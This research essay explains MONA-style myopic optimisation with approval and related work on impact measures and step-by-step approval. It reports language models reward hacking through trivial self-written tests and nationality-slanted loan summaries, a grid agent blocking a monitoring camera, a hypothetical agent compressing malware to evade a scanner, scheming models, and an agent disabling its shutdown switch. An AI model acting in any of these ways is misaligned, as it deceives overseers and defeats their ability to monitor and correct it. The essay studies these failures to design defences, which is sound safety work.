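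Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This is harder when a hack takes several steps, because an early step can weaken the checks on a later one and the agent may reach situations nobody has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game how good it was. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward only roughly measures what people want, the approver may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is a discovery or a hack.

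Suppose the owner of the shop trains her assistant in ten-day runs, and its reward is the income the till records. Reordering earns 1 a day. The assistant can spend a day signing with a better supplier, which earns nothing that day and raises income to 5 a day afterwards. It can also spend a day altering the till to count every sale five times. Reordering every day earns 10 over the run. Signing on day 1 earns 45, as does altering the till on day 1. Doing both on the first two days earns 200, so ordinary training favours an assistant that does both.

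Under MONA, the owner scores each step by how useful she expects it to be. Suppose that on day 1 signing scores 3 because she expects the supplier to be worth it, reordering scores 1, and altering the till scores 0 because she sees no point in it. The assistant learns to sign and to leave the till alone, even though the owner never thought of the trick. If it alters the till by chance during training, the inflated income counts towards its steps on later days, not towards the alteration.

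The same arrangement would also block a good idea that the owner couldn't understand. If the work on the till had really brought in more customers for reasons she didn't foresee, the assistant still wouldn't have learned to do it.

### What MONA changes in the objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards the step that maximises its reward for that step plus the expected discounted rewards for all later steps, up to the end of the episode at step T:

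$$r(x_i,u_i)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(x_j,u_j)\Bigr]$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds a score from the approver:

$$r^I(x_i,u_i)+r^A(x_i,u_i)$$

The immediate reward is r^I. The approval r^A is the approver's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version between these two, which counts the rewards of M steps and then adds approval. With their indices adjusted so that M = 1 gives the MONA objective exactly, it is

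$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\gamma^{k}\,r^I(x_{i+k},u_{i+k})\;+\;r^A(x_{i+M-1},u_{i+M-1})\Bigr]$$

This has the same form as the receding-horizon problem, with M as the optimisation horizon and approval in place of the terminal value. M cuts off later rewards, whereas a low discount factor would make them fade gradually. The cutoff is less complete when M is above 1, because rewards beyond the present step's horizon still shape how the agent will act on its next few steps, and those actions affect how much reward it can get from the present one.

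MONA doesn't change the commitment length. The agent still takes one step, sees what happens and chooses again, and it still completes whole episodes in training. The training program then splits each episode into one-step episodes before it updates the model, so the update never credits a reward to an earlier step.

A theorem in the paper identifies what an agent has a reason to influence under each objective. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing with arrows from each action to the states it affects, and from states to rewards. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is trying to maximise with that action. Under ordinary training, an action affects the present state, which affects the next, and so on to the last reward, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward.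 Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so the paths end at the immediate reward and the approval.

A MONA agent can still influence the approval it receives. It has an incentive to make the approver think well of its current step, by deception if necessary, but no incentive to use that step to set up a hack that would increase its reward later.

How a MONA agent behaves depends on what the approver knows. If approval equals the exact value function for the rewards, the agent behaves optimally, like the one-step shop assistant with exact terminal values. Farquhar and colleagues take this as proof that MONA could in principle find the best policy for any task. The same argument applies to a faulty reward. If the owner's scores were exact forecasts of the income the till will record, altering the till would get a high score and the assistant would learn to do it.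 MONA protects the owner because she scores steps by what she understands and wants, so she gives no credit for altering the till.

Approval scores don't have to be perfect for the agent to do well. If approval equals the value function of some expert's policy, the agent gets at least as much expected reward as the expert from every state. It can do better because it picks the best next step at each point, while the scores are calculated as if the expert takes over afterwards.

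### Experiments with tests and loans

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected how the model learned to take the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the model's tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. The task used a cleaned and extended set of 1,149 problems, with 500 reserved for evaluation.

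After about 500 updates, the model under ordinary training was cheating consistently. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned any list unchanged. Later, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer.

The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests not used in training. It also tried writing trivial tests during training, but the easy marks it later earned on them never counted towards the reward for writing them. The result held across ten runs of each method.

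The set-up limits how far the result applies to ordinary use. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this changed how the model explored and learned.

The loan task tests whether rewarding a model's decision can shape what it wrote earlier. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

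Under ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit. It wrote more favourable summaries for one nationality than for the other, then used the tone to make its decision. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced its performance. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Under MONA, the reward for the decision could not train the model to slant the summary.

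In both tasks, a step was a whole reply. Replies in the programming task could be up to 4,096 tokens long, so a one-step horizon still left room for a lot of planning within a reply.

### How behaviour changed with the horizon

Two-step tasks allow only two horizons. To try longer ones, the researchers used a simulated four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants only one box delivered, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both boxes unseen.

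An episode lasts at most 50 moves. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, so blocking the camera always increases the total reward if the agent has time to finish. An agent that looks only one move ahead considers just the penalty for that move. For approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the value function of an agent that delivers one box and stops. In some versions, they added random errors to imitate a less reliable approver.

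They then varied M from 1 to 50. With exact approval, the agent at M = 1 delivered one box as intended. As M grew, there were more starting positions from which it blocked the camera. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to deliver any box, and it needed a longer one to do the task reliably. Even when the errors in the approval were large, some values of M gave good performance with no hacking.

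That middle range depended on how hard the hack was. In another version of the grid, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without hacking. A designer would have trouble using this, because they would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

Removing approval from MONA separates its effect from that of the short horizon. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. The short horizon prevented the hack, while approval enabled a short-sighted agent to do the task competently.

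A short horizon might also work by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. To check this, the researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and learned to deliver one box in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. So MONA must have changed what training reinforced, at least in this small world.

Farquhar and colleagues designed all these tasks to allow a multi-step hack. One more task, a series of auctions between two agents, gave no useful comparison because the agents ended up bidding up to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA. The researchers had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try several ways of colluding, but none lasted.

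### Approval that depends on results

The most informative failure came when the researchers changed the approval signal in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision in place of an approver's judgement of the summary. The agent in training still optimised only one step, but it learned to slant its summaries again because the slant influenced the fixed copy's decision, which determined the approval.

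When this agent wrote a summary, it had no reason to cooperate with its later self, because the reward for its loan decision didn't count towards the summary. It still gained from a result one step later, because the approval score included that result. A one-step horizon in the optimiser therefore doesn't limit how far ahead the agent optimises if someone measures later results and includes them in the score.

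Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The approver imagines finishing the task herself and asks whether the step would help | It excludes plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The approver predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | She has to see why the step helps |
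| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes that prediction | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and simply report a high score |
| The approver finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and her result becomes the score | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
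| The agent finishes the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

They expect the approver's own prediction will often be the right choice, and they designed the rewards in their main experiments that way. The approver can spend as long as she likes on the prediction, since training can wait, but she should avoid using what actually happened after the step.

### A follow-up with learned approval

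People can't score every step of a long training run, so a practical version of MONA would probably need a model that predicts their approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world. He began with the data DeepMind released from its own runs. At the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they are not an independent replication because they come from the original runs.

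He then replaced the exact approval with two simple learned models. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. He used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

Heath trained agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or learn to hack. His result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval can preserve MONA's protection in an agent that is good at its task.

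### Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

The debate over myopic training is older than MONA. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out several objections in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. Ngo and those who defended the method against him agreed that training on immediate reward need not produce an agent that thinks only about the immediate future.

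A scheming model, for example, which performs well in training to gain power later, could earn full approval at every step. MONA doesn't reward it for working towards that end, but doesn't necessarily remove the aim. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, although MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, a model with an ingrained character might still pursue them.

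MONA could even encourage long-term aims, because approving steps that will bring benefits years later resembles training on short episodes with distant targets, which worries Carlsmith. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because the language models took only two steps per episode and nobody tested whether they had aims beyond the episode.

A model may also reason its way to cooperating with its past and future selves. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 in the present episode if pressed, but loses it 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode should press. But it might refrain if it expects its earlier and later selves to reason exactly as it does. Its earlier self would then presumably have made the same choice, so it would end the present episode with 1 − 10 = −9 if it pressed and 0 if it didn't.

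Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, and an agent doesn't know which step it is on. Pressing brings a certain gain of 1 and a possible loss of 10, so the agent refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is still in training might give up some reward now in case it is already in use.

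One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* replies that the usual training methods discourage such cooperation, at least in a model that seeks reward. These methods reinforce each step according to the reward that follows it, so they should favour pressing the button if the model meets similar choices in training. The commenter expects more cooperation from methods that copy whole agents with high total reward. This fits the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training was one cause of cooperation across time. MONA's language-model experiments used the kind of training that should discourage it. But the reply applies only to situations that resemble training, and a capable model could first reach the argument for cooperation after training ends.

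The essay proposes building agents that reason in a deliberately limited way, so that they always defect against copies of themselves and never doubt which step they are on. *Causal decision theory*, under which an agent counts only what its action causes, meets most of the conditions. But such an agent can often do better by turning itself into one that cooperates, so it may not stay limited.

### Who does the long-range thinking?

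Ngo also objected that myopic training makes the approver, rather than the agent, predict the consequences of an action. If an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the developer can wait to give a reward until the reply shows whether the email was a good idea. With myopic training, the approver has to judge the email as soon as the agent sends it.

Defenders of myopic training answered that someone has to predict effects decades away anyway, because no training run can wait that long. If nobody trusts the agent to decide which distant results are good, the approver has to make the prediction, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The defenders also suggested that the approver could wait until the end of an episode and review everything that happened before scoring each step.

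Ngo replied that this last suggestion would bring the old problem back. If the agent's early steps lead the approver to believe that things went very well, she will score those steps highly, and training will reinforce the manipulation. In the loan experiment with the fixed copy, slanted summaries returned once approval depended on what happened next, which supports his point. MONA addresses this problem by requiring that approval not depend on observed results, though this makes the approver's task harder.

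A broader objection is that plans that reliably bring about distant results must come from reasoning about those results. If a short-sighted agent produces such plans, either it isn't really short-sighted or the approver has done the reasoning. If the approver did, the plans can be only as good as her foresight. If she relies on a powerful AI system to improve her foresight, that system may be as dangerous as the agent she wanted to avoid.

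One reply is that even if an agent reasons about the far future, this doesn't make it dangerous. A structural engineer predicts how a bridge will behave in fifty years so that she can hand in a sound design today, and she needn't have any goal for fifty years from now. If an agent likewise uses long-range reasoning only to do well on its present step, it has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later one. Critics answer that the same reasoning may produce both skill at making plans succeed and readiness to deceive when deception would help, so training can't easily keep one without the other. MONA's experiments don't test this, because the hacks were simple and the models were weaker than those the argument concerns.

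They also don't show how a strong agent would treat an approver who judges it by predicted results. Ngo argued that such approval may create much the same incentives as ordinary reward. If an approver favours whatever she expects to bring in more berries, the agent will learn to gather resources and protect itself, because she can see that these help. The defenders reply that she can also see when the agent is doing something terrible to get berries, and can withhold approval. A small mistake in a reward for berries can make a disastrous plan the best one, because training searches through long sequences of steps for the highest total. This is less likely with a small mistake in approval, because every step of the plan would have to look good to her.

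The reply depends on the approver remaining a good judge. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent proposes to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If the approver reads the novel, the propaganda may persuade her to approve it. If she doesn't read it, she can't tell how it will affect others. This kind of persuasion needs only one step, so MONA isn't designed to prevent it.

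An agent trained with MONA is therefore short-sighted only in that training never searches through its future steps for the sequence that earns the most reward. The approver's predictions can still lead the agent towards results as distant as she can foresee, although the method restricts which distant results training can favour.

### What the restriction costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's safety report of April 2025, lists MONA among "safer design patterns" that can help considerably but are not enough on their own. It presents MONA as a way to limit the planning horizon. The report's main response to faulty rewards is better oversight, and a limited horizon is meant to help when oversight misses bad behaviour.

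The same report warns that a careless version could produce agents incapable of long-term planning. It presents approval as more promising, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. A programmer may recognise that a test covers an important unusual case even if she would never have thought of that case herself. An agent could therefore exceed its approver in some ways, but it probably couldn't find a move like AlphaGo's, whose value top players couldn't see when it was played.

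Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so MONA wasn't worth the loss of performance. They expected this to change as agents became more capable, partly because ordinary training can teach an agent to evade a monitor. For example, an agent might learn to make money by sending malicious software. If training penalises the agent whenever a scanner recognises the code, it may learn to compress the code to avoid detection. With MONA, the agent would gain nothing on the step where it compressed the code, unless the approver thought doing so was useful.

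MONA does not prevent hacks that take only a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, which requires no preparation in the first step. Developers would therefore have to combine MONA with better ways of judging individual steps.

The size of a step therefore matters. If a designer lets the agent write its tests and its program in a single reply, two short steps become one. The reward for the program would then apply to the tests again, and the hack would return even though the formula hadn't changed. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the approver to judge accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than any step that could do unacceptable harm on its own. They don't know how small that is for a very capable agent. Smaller steps are easier to check for harm, but the approver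 may learn less from them about what the agent is working towards.

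## How can steps that were each approved reach an end nobody approved?

Approving every step ensures an acceptable outcome only if the approver has consistent preferences, sees what each step leads to, and accepts only improvements. If any of these conditions fails, she can approve every step and still reach an outcome she would have rejected.

### When step-by-step approval works

Suppose one approver reviews every step. She sees the resulting state fully, including what will follow from it if nobody acts further, and she accepts a step only if she prefers the new state to the present one. Her preferences don't change and are *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A.

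The approver must then prefer the final state to the starting state. She prefers state 1 to the start and state 2 to state 1, so by transitivity she prefers state 2 to the start. The same reasoning applies to every later state. This holds whatever the agent's aims are and however far ahead it plans.

The shop's owner might still have done better. Suppose she values the shop at 100. One step raises the value to 105 but leaves no room for further improvement, while another raises it to 103 and allows later steps to raise it to 150. If the agent proposes only the step to 105, she will accept it. An agent with its own preferences can therefore choose among the improvements, but it can't leave her worse off than when she started.

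### Steps that are permissible but not improvements

Approvers often check only whether a step stays within a limit. In the shop, the assistant gives up three days' income to sign three contracts that raise income afterwards. Suppose each contract also commits the shop to buying 30 per cent of its supply from one company, and the owner allows any step that commits up to 40 per cent. The assistant signs one contract a day, each within the limit. After three days it has committed 90 per cent of the supply, although the owner would have rejected a single contract of that size.

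The assistant need not be trying to get around the limit. It would sign the same contracts if the owner had set no limit.

A stricter limit on each step helps, but small steps can still add up to a large total. A limit of 25 per cent would block these contracts but still allow nine contracts of 10 per cent each. With a limit of L per step, n steps can add up to nL. To keep the total within 40 per cent over a year of daily steps, the owner would need to limit each step to about 0.11 per cent, which would rule out almost any useful contract. A cumulative budget of 40 per cent would stop the assistant at the second contract.

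The rule fails because "within 40 points of" does not carry over from one step to the next the way "better than" does. An approver who accepts any loss of up to 1 per step has the same problem, since she can lose 50 over fifty steps. A multi-step reward hack can also pass review this way if no single step breaks a rule.

### Changes too small to matter

An approver may sincerely judge every step to be an improvement and still go wrong, because the harm in each step is too small to affect her judgement. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the best-known example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) retells it with a woman called Alice.

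Alice wears a machine that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. She first experiments with the dial and finds that she can tell distant settings apart but feels no difference in comfort between neighbouring ones. After that, she may turn the dial up by one setting each week and receive $10,000 each time, but she can never turn it back. Each turn seems to bring her $10,000 without making her less comfortable. At 1,000, however, she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would return all the money to go back to zero.

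Alice prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000, so her preferences are not transitive. Quinn thought they were natural in her situation and that her mistake was choosing one setting at a time. He thought she should pick a reasonable stopping point at the beginning and stop there, even though one more turn will still look better. If she correctly foresaw how tempting that turn would be, reaching the stopping point gives her no new reason to change the plan.

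Alice could also protect herself by refusing to start, if she expects she would otherwise go all the way. But then she would give up the money from the early settings, which hardly hurt. Quinn's solution lets her keep that money, provided she can stop where she planned to even when she would prefer to continue.

In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them. On his view, if Alice really has such preferences, she should go on to 1,000, because at every earlier setting she would be worse off staying than moving. Even if he is right about what is rational for Alice, approving each step doesn't protect someone with her preferences, since she would pay $10 million to undo the result.

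Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that what Quinn describes is impossible. Suppose Alice turns the dial up one setting at a time and writes down how she feels at each. If she feels no discomfort at 0, and each setting feels the same as the one before, she must feel no discomfort at 1,000 either. But she is in terrible pain there, so at least one turn must change how she feels. The change may only be in how likely she is to feel discomfort. In their illustration, Alice has an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort at setting 10 and a 19 per cent chance at setting 11. She could easily miss the difference when comparing the two settings directly, but she can still ask whether $10,000 is worth an extra percentage point of risk.

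A weaker form of the puzzle remains, which Voorhoeve and Binmore credit to Erik Carlson. Alice may admit that a turn can slightly increase her pain, but reason that so small an increase never outweighs $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify this reasoning as a common shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein described. When two options are nearly equal in one respect and clearly different in another, people often ignore the first and decide by the second.

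The shortcut can make someone's choices circular. Suppose an employer comparing three job applicants ignores 1-point differences in their scores. If two applicants differ clearly on both scores, she picks the more intelligent one.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

If she has provisionally chosen Z, she will agree to replace Z with Y, because Y has more experience and about the same intelligence. She will then agree to replace Y with X for the same reason. But she prefers Z to X when she compares them directly, so the two replacements she approved have left her with someone she likes less than her original choice. Tversky found that he could get people to choose inconsistently in this way by arranging a suitable sequence of options, so a planner who chose the sequence of proposals could presumably do the same to an approver.

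Voorhoeve and Binmore conclude that a rational person would revise such preferences once she saw where they led. To see how much the shortcut could harm Alice, suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for her as losing 20n² dollars. The turn from 249 to 250 adds pain equivalent to losing $9,980, so it is just worth taking. At 250 she is $1.25 million better off than at the start. The next turn adds pain equivalent to losing $10,020, so she should refuse it. If she ignores each increase because it is close to the last one, she loses all her gains by setting 500, and at 1,000 she is $10 million worse off than at the start.

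If she compared each setting with zero instead of with the previous setting, she would stop at 500. She would end no worse off than she started, but she would lose what she had at 250. To stop at 250, she has to weigh the small increases properly or fix the stopping point in advance.

### Approval by a majority

A group can accept a series of changes that leads to a bad end even if every member has consistent preferences and sees every state fully. Suppose three voters divide 100 points among themselves, each wants as many as possible, and any change to the division needs two votes.

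| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| After the first vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| After the second vote | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 10 | 90 | 2 and 3 |

A majority accepts each change and nobody votes against their own interest, yet voters 1 and 2 both prefer the start to the end. The majority is different each time, so the group has no single set of preferences for transitivity to apply to.

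This can happen to any division, because at least one voter always has something that the other two can vote to take and split between them. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result about such situations in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976).

His theorem concerns voters choosing between policies that differ in more than one respect, such as tax levels and defence spending. Each policy is a point in a space, and in the simplest version each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal point. As *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* summarises the result, if every policy can be beaten by some alternative in a majority vote, then all points in the space belong to the same cycle. Someone who chooses the proposals and their order can therefore lead the voters from any policy to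 any other through a series of majority votes.

The theorem applies only when policies vary along at least two dimensions. If three voters disagree only about the size of a budget and want 20, 50 and 80, a budget of 50 beats every alternative. A majority always prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to 50, so the group behaves like a single consistent approver. With two dimensions, a policy that beats all others exists only if the voters' ideal points balance around it in a particular way. A small shift in one voter's ideal can upset that balance.

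McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond voters who judge policies by their distance from an ideal point. The result also holds if small changes in policy never cause sudden jumps in how much a voter likes it, and no two voters have matching preferences even within a small region. A series of votes between two options at a time can then reach virtually any policy, including policies that are worse for every voter than some available alternative.

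The agenda setter in these proofs knows what every voter wants, can make as many proposals as she needs, and is the only one who can make them. If the ideal points are close to balanced, she may need many small moves to get far from the centre, and ordinary competition between proposals tends to end near the centre.

The theorem also assumes that voters compare only the two policies in front of them. Voters who look ahead can behave differently. If the three voters know the whole agenda in the table and expect no further votes, they can work backwards from the last vote, in which (0, 10, 90) would beat (60, 0, 40). Voter 1 then knows that accepting 60 in the second vote would leave her with nothing, so she votes with voter 2 to keep (50, 50, 0), which also survives the third vote.

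Foresight protects voters 1 and 2 in this case, but it depends on knowing which proposals are still to come. If the agenda setter reveals the third division only after the second vote, voter 1 cannot see that she should refuse the 60. Voters who know that more proposals are coming, but not what they are, may distrust every change, including those that would help them.

Requiring unanimity would remove the problem, even if voters didn't look ahead. Every voter would have to gain from each change, so every voter would prefer the end to the start. But one voter could block a change that would help everyone else. In the table, voter 3 would have blocked the first change, and no other change to the starting division could have passed either, because one voter can gain only if another loses. A panel of critics like the one in Drexler's open agency would face the same choice of voting rule if it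 votes on plans.

### Comparing each step with the state the last one left

Even a single approver with consistent preferences has to decide what to compare a new state with. Someone who reviews only the changes since the last version of a document, for instance, takes every earlier change for granted. Researchers faced the same choice when they tried to measure the *side effects* of an agent's actions, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. They had to choose a *baseline*, the state to compare the agent's results with.

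Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted from the agent's reward a penalty for how far it had moved the world from the baseline. One of their measures, relative reachability, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised more than breaking one.

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the starting state would become unreachable, so the agent took the dish off the belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without doing so.

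The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. This baseline already includes the customer eating the sushi, but it causes a different problem. In another simulation, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a side effect on every later step. The agent collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break. On a scale from 0 for this behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, agents with the usual discounted versions of relative reachability scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

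Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the *stepwise* baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to avoid this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. The agent is penalised once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. It also has no reason to interfere with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline in a revised version of their paper, and with it both relative reachability and Turner's measure did well in all three of their main test worlds.

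Turner's measure, *attainable utility*, looks at the agent's ability to pursue other objectives. In the notation of the earlier sections, with ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for step u in state x is

$$\sum_i\,\bigl|\,Q_i(x,u)-Q_i(x,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

where Q_i is the largest discounted total the agent could obtain under auxiliary reward i after that step. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. In Turner's experiments, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

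A stepwise comparison can make a large effect look small. In one of Turner's tests, a switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within the first two steps. With Turner's discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running is worth 250 in total if the agent disables the switch at once. It is worth 249 if the agent does nothing for one step, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these values, which is 1. If disabling the switch were compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250.

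To correct this, Turner and colleagues had the agent predict the results of doing nothing for several more steps after either the action or the alternative. The agent predicted that it would still be running if it disabled the switch, and that otherwise it would have been off for some time. This difference made the penalty for disabling the switch large. The agent with these predictions left the switch alone, while the one without them disabled it.

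### What a stepwise comparison leaves out

Predictions of this kind detect harm that an action will lead to, but they give the agent no reason to prevent that harm later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to go to the shops. Once the door is open, that becomes part of the baseline for every later step. The agent incurs no further penalty for leaving it open, even if strangers may walk in.

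In her second example, an agent is driving a car towards a red light and a pedestrian. When the agent accelerates, it receives a penalty because the car is predicted to hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing more. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent stops later. A moment afterwards, driving through the red light is the default outcome, so continuing adds no penalty, while braking would change that outcome and probably add another penalty.

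The contracts show more exactly what a stepwise comparison misses. Let the penalty be the percentage of supply committed beyond the baseline.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Each later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with doing nothing on that day | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Compared with never having acted | 30 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The stepwise penalties add up to 90, so an assistant that counts all three in its plan accounts for the whole commitment. The stepwise baseline is a bigger problem for the owner who allows up to 40 per cent a day, because she checks each 30 and never adds them up. If she compared the shop with its state before the first contract, she would see 60 on the second day and refuse. The stepwise baseline also gives the assistant no reason to cancel a contract after signing it, whereas the baseline from before the first contract would penalise it 90 a day until it cancelled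 one.

Vika suggests returning to the comparison with never having acted, and using the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own useful work. If the agent earns a reward for every step the vase is intact, it loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt. It would still have a reason to close the door, because an open door isn't part of the task. But the designer then has to define what counts as the task staying done, which may be harder than recognising when it is first achieved.

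Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. A better default would be to keep following the road, but such a default has to be defined separately for each task.

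Recent work uses the same ideas for more capable systems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) prioritises an attainable-utility penalty over the task in an agent meant to accept human correction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, compare each action with a cautious default for that step and adjust the penalty so that the average rate of bad outcomes stays near a target. Limiting the average still lets the total grow with the number of steps. At a rate of 1 per cent, ten thousand steps could include a hundred bad outcomes.

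### Planned and unplanned accumulation

Approved steps can add up to an unapproved end because an agent plans it or because nobody tracks the total. The three contracts are part of a plan, and an assistant that looks only three days ahead signs none of them. Limiting the optimisation horizon therefore prevents planned accumulation, unless the terminal value or the approval puts the distant income back into the assistant's objective.

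Suppose that each day the assistant can commit another 1 per cent of the supply to a company that immediately pays it 0.1. An assistant that looks one day ahead accepts every day, because 1.1 is more than 1. After 90 days it has committed 90 per cent of the supply, just as it did with the contracts. If its objective leaves out the harm done by the total commitment, it accepts every day whether its horizon N is 1 or 90. If its objective includes the harm, a short horizon makes matters worse, because the harm falls beyond it. The fishing agent with too short a horizon ran down its stock for the same reason.

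The voters can also reach an unapproved end without a long plan. Suppose voter 3 makes all the proposals, in whole numbers, and looks only one vote ahead. From (34, 33, 33), the best she can get through is (0, 34, 66), with voter 2's support. She then offers voter 1 one point and gets (1, 0, 99). She has taken almost everything in two votes, although she made the first proposal without planning the second.

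No one needs to want the end. If three employees each sign one of the 30 per cent contracts without knowing about the others, together they commit 90 per cent. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has used Quinn's puzzle to model procrastination. Every day, a person who is both planner and approver prefers to delay one more day, and she eventually fails to do something she wanted to do and regrets it.

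The owner might not be able to tell from her record of approvals whether the assistant had a plan, since the record would show only a series of commitments within her limit. She could learn more from the earlier test of announcing that the three contracts have become worthless. The announcement would stop an assistant that was searching ahead for the later income, but not one that was collecting 0.1 a day.

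## What happens to goals and errors over long runs of steps in present AI agents?

In tests published in 2026, most language-model agents kept an assigned goal through dozens of rounds of decisions, even under pressure to drop it. But many of the same models lost the goal when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from it. Even when an agent keeps its goal, a small chance of a mistake at each step adds up over a long run, and some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

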